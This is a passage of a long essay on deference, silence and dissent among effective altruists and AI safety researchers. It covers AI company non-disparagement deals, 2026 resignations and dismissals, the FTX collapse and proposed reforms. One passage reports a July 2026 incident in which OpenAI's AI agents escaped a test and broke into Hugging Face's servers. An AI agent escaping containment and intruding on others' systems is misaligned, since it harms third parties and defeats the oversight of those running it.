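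In July 2024 Habryka reported on LessWrong that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included them in some severance deals and was removing them. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The agreements seem to have affected far fewer people than OpenAI's, but anyone who had taken the silence of Anthropic's former staff as a good sign now had reason to reconsider.

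Current employees face other limits. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of general AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Two months later Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such systems, left OpenAI after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he complained of tightening limits on his published research. He also thought that people too easily dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. In a June 2024 open letter, covered in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, current and former staff of the AI companies asked for a protected way to raise concerns.

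None of this explains why outsiders were quiet, since donors and independent institutes hadn't signed anything. The contracts did more harm by keeping information from them. The people who knew the most about OpenAI couldn't share it, and outsiders didn't know that they couldn't. Ngo makes a similar point about Christiano's silence while Christiano worked at OpenAI. He says that it is normal not to criticise an employer, but that it does harm when people trust the employer because they don't know that its staff would never criticise it.

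### Spoiling things for everybody else

Ngo was afraid that OpenAI would be angry with the whole alignment community, not with Shimi alone. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. If one hot-headed critic can make every safety researcher lose access, perhaps each critic should wait until most of the others agree.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument against publishing criticism than against releasing a dangerous virus, because other people can answer a blog post and its author can retract it. The curse also works in reverse when one nervous colleague talks a writer out of publishing. A community that worries only about reckless speech will end up saying too little, and it won't easily notice, because nobody sees the abandoned posts.

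### Conjecture's accusation

In October 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had become one of the most outspoken critics of the larger companies. The essay accused people in the AI companies and the safety community of privately believing that the race should stop while publicly asking for something milder, to seem reasonable and keep their influence. It argued that this was dishonest and undermined anyone who openly asked for a stop.

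One commenter replied that Leahy had this backwards. The heads of the leading companies had publicly acknowledged that AI might destroy humanity, and Leahy regularly cited them in making his own case. The commenter argued that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never existed, and Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, the companies' leaders would have dismissed the subject as science fiction and campaigners would have found it far harder to get a hearing. The commenter also objected to treating people as liars because they preferred a different way of reducing the risk.

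A second commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because Leahy was complaining that people who already ran these companies sent mixed signals about a danger they believed in. The commenter argued that this made Leahy's job harder than if the same people had spoken plainly. The first commenter replied that Leahy had publicly wished the companies didn't exist, and that in that case other companies would have taken their place. The second conceded that this was fair.

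They were probably each right about a different question. It helped campaigners that the founders of the leading companies were worried about AI. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, cited the chief executives' signatures on the 2023 statement to show that fear of extinction isn't a fringe view. But this doesn't excuse someone already running a company for answering vaguely when asked what he thinks. The vague answers weren't necessarily lies, either. People who think a global stop is unattainable can sincerely campaign for something else, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer a stop.

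### Should safety researchers take a public stance?

The argument resumed in 2025, this time about employees. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau addressed people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer and who thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. They asked them to say so publicly, and to say that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until somebody knew how to do it safely.

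Several employees answered, and they disagreed. One who worked on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". He was about 70 per cent confident that a decades-long moratorium would be an improvement, and said he could express such views inside the company with little social penalty. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but defended a colleague's right to argue for one. Some of the people who hadn't criticised the race had no objection to it. Another OpenAI employee, for example, thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, and felt good about speeding it up.

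The most informative exchange was between Nate Soares of MIRI and Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind. Nanda didn't think a ban was achievable, and he expected a public statement from him to either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues whose cooperation he needed. He doubted that even 50 of the thousands of people at the AI companies would sign up. He also doubted that they would add much, because Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had helped invent the technology, was already saying similar things.

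Soares wanted researchers to mention in passing, every time they went on a podcast, that the situation was crazy and that it would be better if everyone stopped. He wasn't asking anyone to campaign, and he thought that even 12 respected people inside one company could make the opinion easier to express there. Several elected officials had also told him they had noticed that company staff never asked to be shut down along with everyone else, and that they doubted the staff really believed in the danger.

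Nanda said that staff at a large company need permission to speak to the media, and that the communications department often insists on being able to edit a podcast before it goes out. He thought somebody who kept making such remarks would probably stop getting permission. He didn't expect the company to fire anyone for the opinion itself, though it might if they defied a direct instruction. He was more worried that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. Soares thought that a company that withdrew permission over such a casual remark would be using its safety researchers to look responsible, and that those researchers should consider leaving.

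Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind joined in, saying they had once agreed with Nanda but now thought that fear of bad publicity was mostly a herd effect, in which hardly anyone acts on their own opinion because everyone is watching everyone else. At OpenAI, they had been afraid to speak publicly even when they hardly cared whether they kept the job. They suggested looking for a statement so reasonable that the company would plainly be wrong to fire someone for making it.

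Nanda advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. The advice is sensible, but few listeners will follow it. He admitted that people might draw wrong conclusions from his own podcast appearances, but thought the appearances were worth that risk. Whether he was right depends on what he achieves inside Google DeepMind, which outsiders can't see. Anyone who followed his advice consistently would also have to stop treating the presence of thoughtful researchers at a company as a sign that things there are under control.

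### The resignations of September 2026

Most criticism of the companies had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's own staff had rarely rebuked it publicly until 7 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan reported that Coxon thought people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed that no competitor would be as careful. Two days later *Time* published an interview with him, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026).

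Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Both wrote while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

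Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He had meant to explain his reasons at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. He described many former colleagues as "terrified" of what they were building, and trapped between carrying on and leaving the work to less conscientious people. He wanted companies to reveal how fast their systems were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check their safety measures. He also pointed out that companies might currently break competition law by agreeing to slow down together.

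Benton said the problem was "not about one particular company", and suggested that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. As a former employee, he may have put it this way out of loyalty, but it also follows from his view that competition is to blame.

### Soares on Anthropic

Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was less forgiving in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He wasn't sure whether a company could be right to build a dangerous technology if others would build it less carefully, but he accepted for the sake of argument that it might be. He still thought that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it, and that Anthropic wasn't doing so.

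Soares's main example was a television interview in September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, which is what Hubinger had just written. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was talking about the "chance that things go wrong". This weakens the commenter's reply to Conjecture, because a chief executive's warning helps campaigners only if he will repeat it when a journalist asks.

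Ten days later the LessWrong user CA23 published a much longer critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026). CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on safety research, and then gamble on using superintelligence to take some decisive action to make the world safe. CA23 expected the lead to last less than a month. But in keeping with the norm of charity, the critique begins with six arguments in Anthropic's favour, including that commercial success gives it political influence and that it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices.

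### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to an early account, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

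A week later the three published a letter denying the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the bodies they addressed it to, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined the month before. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in independent safety monitors.

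ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details except that its work required a high degree of trust. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead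 of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this. A company may have good reasons to restrict what its staff send out, even to an evaluator it has invited in, and to keep the details of a personnel case private. But OpenAI had a similar case in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, mainly, it said, for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him that he would have received just a warning if he hadn't also sent the board a memo about poor security. In both cases, OpenAI objected to safety staff talking to people outside the normal chain of command who could have checked what the company was saying. Even if all four broke the rules, their colleagues will have learned to be careful about whom they talk to.

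### Were people hiding their opinions?

Hubinger was alarmed before September 2026, when he said so in a form that newspapers would quote. Benton, whom he used to manage, says that Hubinger means what he wrote and has worked on these problems for almost a decade. So he can't have been quiet earlier because he thought things were going well, and the same is presumably true of many of the colleagues Benton describes.

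A simple model based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1970s work on crowds helps explain how opinions can stay hidden and then come out all at once. Suppose ten researchers all think their company is reckless. The first will speak even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first researcher were slightly more cautious and also waited for one other person, nobody would speak, although all ten would still think the company was reckless. An outsider judging by public statements would wrongly conclude that they were content.

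Benton's essay is the clearest example, since he says Coxon's resignation prompted him to speak sooner. The employees' open letter in July may have prompted others too. However, the model can't be the whole explanation, because the facts were also changing. When AI agents broke into a real company's servers, some people probably became more worried, and those already worried had a concrete example to cite.

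While working at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks could say alarming things about AI in general and about the company's lack of a plan. That suggests some people had exaggerated the danger of speaking out, at least at Anthropic by 2026. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened to a junior researcher in 2021, before chief executives talked about extinction on television. Fear of speaking out looks better founded at OpenAI, though how much better depends on whose account of the dismissals is right.

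Few of the people who kept quiet were deferring in the strict sense. Ngo was frightened, OpenAI's former employees had signed contracts, and Nanda has concluded that he does more good by being discreet. Hoffman worried in 2017 that newcomers would take the silence for approval. Any who did were deferring to a judgement that many of the experts had never made.

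## What did the collapse of FTX show about trust in leaders and donors?

Effective altruism's leaders said little in public about the AI companies, but they praised Sam Bankman-Fried openly and often. He turned out to be running one of the largest financial frauds in American history. Ordinary members had trusted their leaders, leaders had trusted a donor, and people had assumed that somebody else had checked. Critics tend to call the movement's part in this a failure of deference, but these were three different mistakes, and deference explains only some of what went wrong.

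### How he became a leading donor

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in about 2012 and talked to him about earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at a trading firm. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024), a podcast interview, MacAskill recalls that this impressed him because most people agreed with such ideas but didn't act on them.

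By about 2017 Bankman-Fried was one of 80,000 Hours' four largest donors and had given at least a tenth of the money it raised in its first six years, according to the forum post *We need an independent investigation* (2024). He also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked there for about two months. He then started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been the Centre's chief executive. A former engineer told TIME that the founders pitched it to recruits as "an EA thing" (*Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2023). Jaan Tallinn lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency, and another donor in the movement, Luke Ding, invested $6 million.

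Bankman-Fried opened the FTX exchange in 2019. By the end of 2021 investors valued it at $40 billion, and he was telling MacAskill that he would give away essentially all of his wealth, starting with about $100 million over the next year and rising to many billions. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had long worked with MacAskill, ran the FTX Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it without pay. In 2022 FTX bought its Anthropic shares, and in less than nine months of that year the fund gave more than $160 million, over a third of what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement had given in 2019. About $33 million of the fund's grants went to three organisations connected to MacAskill.

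MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam [Bankman-Fried]" on 80,000 Hours' podcast. He answered "Very much so!" when Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, texted to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing.

After Alameda's balance sheet leaked in November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. An exchange is supposed to keep deposits, not lend them out as a bank does, but FTX couldn't repay its customers because Alameda had been using their money. More than a million people lost money, and dozens of charitable projects could no longer use grants they had received or expected.

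### What former colleagues reported

Four of Alameda's managers had tried to remove Bankman-Fried in April 2018. In a planning document that TIME obtained, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused their offer to buy him out, and they resigned along with about half of the 30 employees.

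Four people told TIME that around that time, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of the company after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Another person wrote in an email that when they raised doubts with MacAskill, he dismissed the doubts as "rumor".

None of these people claims to have foreseen the fraud, which prosecutors say began in 2019. A former employee points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that anyone who left in 2018 did so before FTX existed, and so couldn't have seen its improper dealings with Alameda first-hand.

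A later warning came in November 2021, when an EA Forum user privately estimated a 10 per cent chance each year that FTX's customers would lose money, expecting hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. The user had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own token. They told all this to one person, who later couldn't remember most of it. The user suspects that such worries seldom reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

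The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* revealed that in July 2022 someone warned a private Slack channel for the movement's leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried, and that his reputation might get much worse. A participant said the message got "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill doesn't recall seeing it.

### MacAskill's explanation

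Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions and Karnofsky didn't respond, so most of what the public knows about the leaders' reasoning comes from MacAskill. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says he heard about the dispute only afterward. The people who left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. Both they and MacAskill expected Alameda to fail.

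When Alameda and FTX instead became enormously successful, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics seemed to agree. The investor most involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. Former employees traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants, and one kept most of his savings on the exchange. Another wrote in March 2023 that before the collapse they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried.

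Success was good evidence against the prediction that Alameda would fail, but poor evidence against the charge that Bankman-Fried lied, since a dishonest person can run a profitable company. The former employees' change of mind was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were looking at the same profits and famous investors as MacAskill. One commenter gave their change of mind no weight. People who stayed on good terms with FTX remained close to a great deal of money, while those who refused suffered professionally.

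MacAskill's account also conflicts with TIME's. He remembers complaints about management, while the magazine's sources say he heard about dishonesty and sexual misconduct, some of it before the confrontation in April 2018. Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment read a draft of his account and told him it was accurate. Naia Bouscal, the former engineer, says he took Bankman-Fried's side in a call with Mac Aulay and "basically threatened" her. MacAskill says he has since asked the person concerned, who remembers a heated conversation but doesn't think he meant to intimidate anyone.

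### What the investigators were asked

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In *EV updates*, Zachary Robinson (2023) announced that they had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this and added that, according to trial testimony, only four people had known.

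Effective Ventures published nothing more, saying that doing so would expose what witnesses had said in confidence and waive legal privileges. The investigation also delayed other accounts. MacAskill had a post ready in March 2023, but he says Mintz came close to threatening to resign if he published it, because the firm feared it would influence witnesses.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over how the organization and the movement's leaders acted before and after the collapse. She said that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried anyway and then shown no interest in reform, and she called for a public investigation by outsiders. *We need an independent investigation* supports her call. Its anonymous author thinks it very unlikely that any leader should have anticipated the fraud, but wants to know who received the warnings and what they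 did about them.

Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that the Centre's trustees had considered allegations against Bankman-Fried and taken no action. One of TIME's sources described an internal inquiry in 2019 that MacAskill helped conduct. Bankman-Fried left the board that year. MacAskill attributes his departure partly to unrelated reasons, such as a wish for a more varied board, and partly to the Centre now employing people who had left Alameda unhappy with him.

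The Charity Commission for England and Wales also investigated, and found that the British charity's trustees had complied with their legal duties and acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding. But according to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*, the inquiry covered the charity's assets, its governance and the trustees' legal obligations, so the regulator could be satisfied without learning who dismissed a warning in 2018.

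### Members who trusted the leaders

MacAskill and others had judged Bankman-Fried to be a force for good, and few members could check that judgement. It is hard to show what members would have done without it. Most FTX customers had presumably never heard of MacAskill. The Future Fund's grantees needed money, and many would have accepted it from any donor who seemed legitimate, so the grants mostly explain their behaviour.

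Deference probably did more harm by discouraging people who had evidence against Bankman-Fried from speaking up. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and closeness to MacAskill made people reluctant to speak, particularly if they hoped to work there. Their reluctance was partly fear for their careers. But another person recalls Bankman-Fried saying "Will and Holden would believe me over you", and adding that nobody else would believe them either. The threat worked only if other members took their opinion of him from MacAskill and Karnofsky.

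### Leaders who trusted a donor

MacAskill now thinks there was "a crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. He had assumed someone so committed to helping others would also be honest. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who dressed shabbily, drove a Corolla and never seemed to take a holiday. Before advising the Future Fund, MacAskill asked a successful crypto investor outside the movement for an opinion, and the investor called Bankman-Fried "a god."

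MacAskill did ask why people who planned to give everything away were living in a $30 million penthouse in the Bahamas, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, told him there was little else to rent. In September 2022 MacAskill heard that FTX was trying to raise money in Saudi Arabia, thought it odd, and asked Singh if anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. He later pleaded guilty to fraud, though MacAskill isn't sure how much Singh knew at the time. Asking Singh had felt like a way to check on the company because, by all the accounts MacAskill has heard, he had seemed kind, thoughtful and honest.

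Self-interest mattered too. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. Self-interest is hard to separate from the halo effect here, because his fortune gave people a reason to want to trust him and also seemed to prove his doubters wrong.

### Nobody's job to check

One commenter on *We need an independent investigation*, who had worked on reform after the collapse, doubted that any group in the movement would have taken responsibility for even $60,000 worth of research into FTX. Open Philanthropy seemed to think it wasn't its job, and the Centre was taking FTX's money. Another member had taken some concerns to the Centre's community health team, which was understaffed and mostly handled disputes between people. Beckstead was the obvious person to take responsibility, and one commenter had the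 impression that MacAskill deferred to him, but Beckstead's job depended on the donor.

A $60,000 investigation would have cost less than 0.05% of what the Future Fund gave away. It might not have uncovered the fraud, but MacAskill says that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and an investigator could have learned that by asking. The Centre had written a policy for checking donors by early 2021, after an earlier cryptocurrency donor got into legal trouble. It has never said publicly how it applied the policy to Bankman-Fried.

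Several people had some of the evidence, and each could reasonably assume that someone better placed was putting it together. Nobody had been asked to assess FTX, so they weren't deferring to anyone's judgement of it.

### Were the professionals fooled too?

The leaders' best defence is that people with far more expertise made the same mistake. Sequoia and BlackRock invested in FTX. Michael Lewis, a leading financial writer, followed Bankman-Fried around for a book and noticed almost nothing wrong. In March 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3 per cent chance of defaulting on any customer funds within the year. Employees just outside the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange.

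This is a good answer to anyone who says the leaders should have detected the fraud, but a weaker one to the complaint that they shouldn't have vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill credits Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the movement, with explaining why venture capitalists are poor guides here. If an investor thinks a start-up has an even chance of failing, a further 2 per cent chance of fraud hardly changes the expected return, because the money is lost either way. But a charity publicly associated with the founder suffers much more from a fraud than from an honest failure.

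The leaders also knew things that investors may not have. One commenter on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* argued that traders understood the business better, but that MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff had more direct information about Bankman-Fried's personality and his relations with colleagues.

Regulators' failure to act was even less reassuring than investors' money, since FTX was in a lightly regulated industry. If the Slack warning was accurate, someone in government was suspicious by July 2022. The favourable opinions also weren't independent of each other. The forum user who had feared a 10 per cent annual risk halved that estimate by March 2022, and cites Sequoia's investment as one reason. MacAskill relied on the same investors, and on former employees who could also see that those investors had backed FTX.

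### What members thought afterwards

The best survey evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, produced with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the survey, 1,312 people answered questions about the crisis in December 2022, and 31 per cent said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. The crisis gave 58 per cent concerns about the movement's central organisations and 48 per cent concerns about those organisations' leaders, but only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre, though trust in the Centre was lower than in the other two.

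Nobody had asked the same trust questions before the collapse, so only satisfaction with the community can be properly compared before and after. Respondents rated their satisfaction about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. The annual survey was already running when FTX failed, and the daily satisfaction ratings it collected also fell.

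A year later, *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported on a smaller sample of 398 people. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre was slightly lower than in December 2022, while trust in 80,000 Hours had not clearly changed. Forty-six per cent wanted the community to change more than it had, and 41 per cent agreed that it had a leadership vacuum. Members who left in disgust were unlikely to answer either survey, so both probably understate the damage.

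Other complaints, such as those about the focus on AI, had been around for years. In the discussion, Moss suggested that the crisis had made people more willing to listen to such complaints. He thought much of the community had previously been "extremely deferential" to its core organisations and had assumed they knew what they were doing.

### Good people or good institutions?

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher, had criticised effective altruism's attitude to risk before the collapse. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she argued that a movement can't rely on well-meaning individuals to limit risk-taking and needs institutions to do it. She agreed with critics that her earlier warnings had been too general to count as a prediction, but thought anyone could have seen the movement becoming more insular and more confident.

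The collapse also caught her publisher, Vox, off guard. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), a Vox article that called for stronger guardrails, disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded the outlet $200,000 that August for a reporting project.

MacAskill has come to a similar view, largely from reading Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studies white-collar crime. Soltes found that offenders often had excellent reputations and seldom weighed costs and benefits before breaking the law. They drifted into crime because nobody around them objected. MacAskill applies this to AI companies, and now thinks proper oversight of them matters more than having leaders who take the risks seriously.

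Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill on Clearer Thinking, thought this view gave too little weight to character. He argued that some people would hardly ever steal, while others would do it with little temptation, and suggested that certain traits might make a person in such a position five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably right, but doubted that anyone could measure those traits reliably enough.

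Bankman-Fried's colleagues had spotted the problem by April 2018, when they wrote in a document that he lied for his own gain. By 2022 some of them no longer trusted their own judgement, and no institution in the movement was responsible for keeping the document on file and asking what had changed.

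## What was proposed to spread power after FTX, and what was done?

Some effective altruists had asked their leaders to share power well before FTX collapsed. Far more people listened afterwards, and by the summer of 2023 MacAskill partly agreed. The movement then broke up its main legal structure, but did much less to change who funded its work.

### Cremer's criticism

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer published an essay about "value-alignment", effective altruists' term for sharing the movement's outlook. She could find no public definition of the term, but thought that in practice it meant accepting enough of the movement's usual beliefs and habits, from its ethics to its diet. Organisations like to hire value-aligned people because they spend less time arguing. Cremer agreed that hiring them makes a team faster, but she thought it would eventually leave the movement unable to notice its own mistakes.

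In her account of how this might happen, leaders fund and hire people who think as they do. Members admire the leaders' intelligence, so when a leader's decision puzzles them, they can't easily tell whether they disagree with it or have failed to understand it, and they may look slow if they ask. People who don't fit in gradually leave, and those who stay agree with each other even more.

Cremer's best evidence was that 81 per cent of effective altruists in a 2019 survey favoured consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Only about 23 per cent of philosophers in another survey did. But a movement for doing the most good will attract consequentialists whoever leads it, so the figures are better evidence that its members think alike than that they defer. Cremer said much of her other evidence came from her own impressions.

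*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated research on human extinction since the field began. Followers of this approach want people to overcome their present biological limits through technology, think the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and give the distant future enormous weight. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp thought that few people alive would accept this, and that a small group who did shouldn't decide which risks humanity takes.

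They also asked why researchers who feared new technologies so rarely considered stopping them. As evidence that bans can work, they cited a 1976 treaty that seems to have ended research into military weather modification. Benson-Tilsen now thinks the field neglected campaigning to stop AI because it deferred to Yudkowsky.

Cremer wrote that her paper with Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Senior scholars warned that criticising the movement's central figures could cost the pair and their institutes funding, and some tried to prevent publication. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. Scholars who tried to stop the paper to protect their grants were acting out of financial dependence rather than deference to funders' judgment. MacAskill replied that he was sorry to hear of it and offered to help fund more such criticism. Cremer and Kemp republished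 the paper in an academic anthology in 2024.

Cremer then circulated a list of reforms, *EA Structural Reforms*, to funders. She was fairly sure of some ideas, including protection for whistleblowers and full reporting of grantmakers' conflicts of interest. Her most contentious proposal was that the movement should be making its funding decisions collectively within five years. She proposed to start with small sums in a safe field and compare several methods. In each, people would weigh the arguments in public, with help from experts, and then vote. Meanwhile, a random sample of members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

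### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", an essay of more than 20,000 words, most of which they had written before FTX failed. They published it anonymously because they thought they could lose jobs and grants for criticizing openly. They also pointed to a pseudonymous entry that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried but won no prize in a recent criticism contest.

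They thought the movement welcomed shallow criticism, such as a claim that a programme's rating should be 12 per cent higher, but resisted criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. They borrowed many reforms from Cremer and set deadlines for many of them.

| Area | Main proposals | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Split the largest grantmakers into smaller, independent ones | 3 years |
| Funding | Halve each organisation's reliance on effective altruist funders and technology billionaires | 5 years |
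| Decision-making | Give members or staff control of organisations' strategy, funding and hiring policy | 3 years |
| Decision-making | Make grants collectively | 5 years |
| Transparency | Publish all funding sources and explain who makes decisions | 6 months |
| Whistleblowing | Offer legal, financial and social support to people who report wrongdoing | 6 months |
| Intellectual diversity | Hire, fund and invite more outside experts and people with unorthodox views | None |

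The authors wanted members to defer less to the movement's leaders and more to outside experts, much as Lewis had in 2017.

John Halstead replied that a movement that adopted all this would come to resemble left-wing environmentalism, which already has far more money. He also complained that people were using FTX to argue for things that had nothing to do with it. That complaint is largely fair, because members voting on grants in 2022 would have known less about Bankman-Fried than the leaders did, and few would have voted to refuse his money. Whistleblower protection is the proposal most clearly relevant to FTX, since some of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had evidence against him and were afraid to speak.

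### MacAskill on centralisation

In June 2023 MacAskill published the essay in which he distinguished authority, deference and persuasion. It was mainly about how centralised effective altruism was and should be, a question he divided into five parts.

He considered the movement very decentralised in ownership, since nobody owns the name "effective altruism". He thought it fairly decentralised in group membership, since anyone can join and nobody can really expel them. He gave the same rating to information flow, meaning whether news and ideas travel only from leaders to members or in other directions too. He put the movement in the middle on decision-making power, meaning how far a few people determine what the whole group does, and on culture, meaning whether members feel free to act on their own judgement or think they should defer to people of high status.

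He thought the movement had "the worst of both worlds". Nobody was in charge of the whole, or responsible for making sure that somebody was in charge of each part, yet many people saw it as a single organisation and assumed that its leaders were dealing with every problem. He warned members that they were often wrong to think better-informed people must have worked something out, especially about things that nobody was doing. People who make this mistake are deferring to a judgement that doesn't exist, which is close to what happened with FTX, when people assumed that somebody else had checked.

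One commenter wondered if being in the middle might have the advantages of both extremes, since people got plenty of feedback from each other but didn't need permission to start something.

MacAskill wanted effective altruism to become more like an academic field than a club. In philosophy, a few people built useful things the field lacked. Two philosophers created a job board, an index of papers and a calendar of conferences, and others founded an open-access journal. Philosophers use these services without taking orders from the people who run them, and they disagree with one another a great deal. MacAskill thought that because effective altruists have much less settled knowledge than physicists, they should disagree about as much as philosophers do.

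He didn't think decentralisation was always better, because a central body can deal with dangerous people more easily and is easier to break up than to create later. But he thought competition was healthy and feared that the movement would get stuck with the beliefs of its first thinkers. He also doubted that anyone could centralise the movement much further, since members who disagreed with the plan could ignore it.

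Adding independent grantmakers gets more good projects funded, but also more harmful ones. Suppose each grantmaker wrongly rejects 40 per cent of good projects and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of harmful ones. With five who judge independently, only about 1 per cent of good projects fail to find a backer, but 41 per cent of harmful ones find one. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes the first point, arguing that no single grantmaker can spot every project worth funding, and a commenter replies with the second, known as the unilateralist's curse.

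MacAskill's suggestions included finding more large donors, giving other people money to distribute, and setting up an organisation to watch for major risks to the movement. He also suggested, less confidently, renaming the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum so that neither would seem to speak for everyone. He planned to leave the British board of Effective Ventures after 11 years, once it had enough trustees. He also planned to stop giving the opening and closing talks at the main conferences for the time being, and to tell journalists that he wasn't the movement's leader. These steps might reduce deference to him, though he expected a few people to attract most of the attention whatever anyone did.

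### Is power really concentrated?

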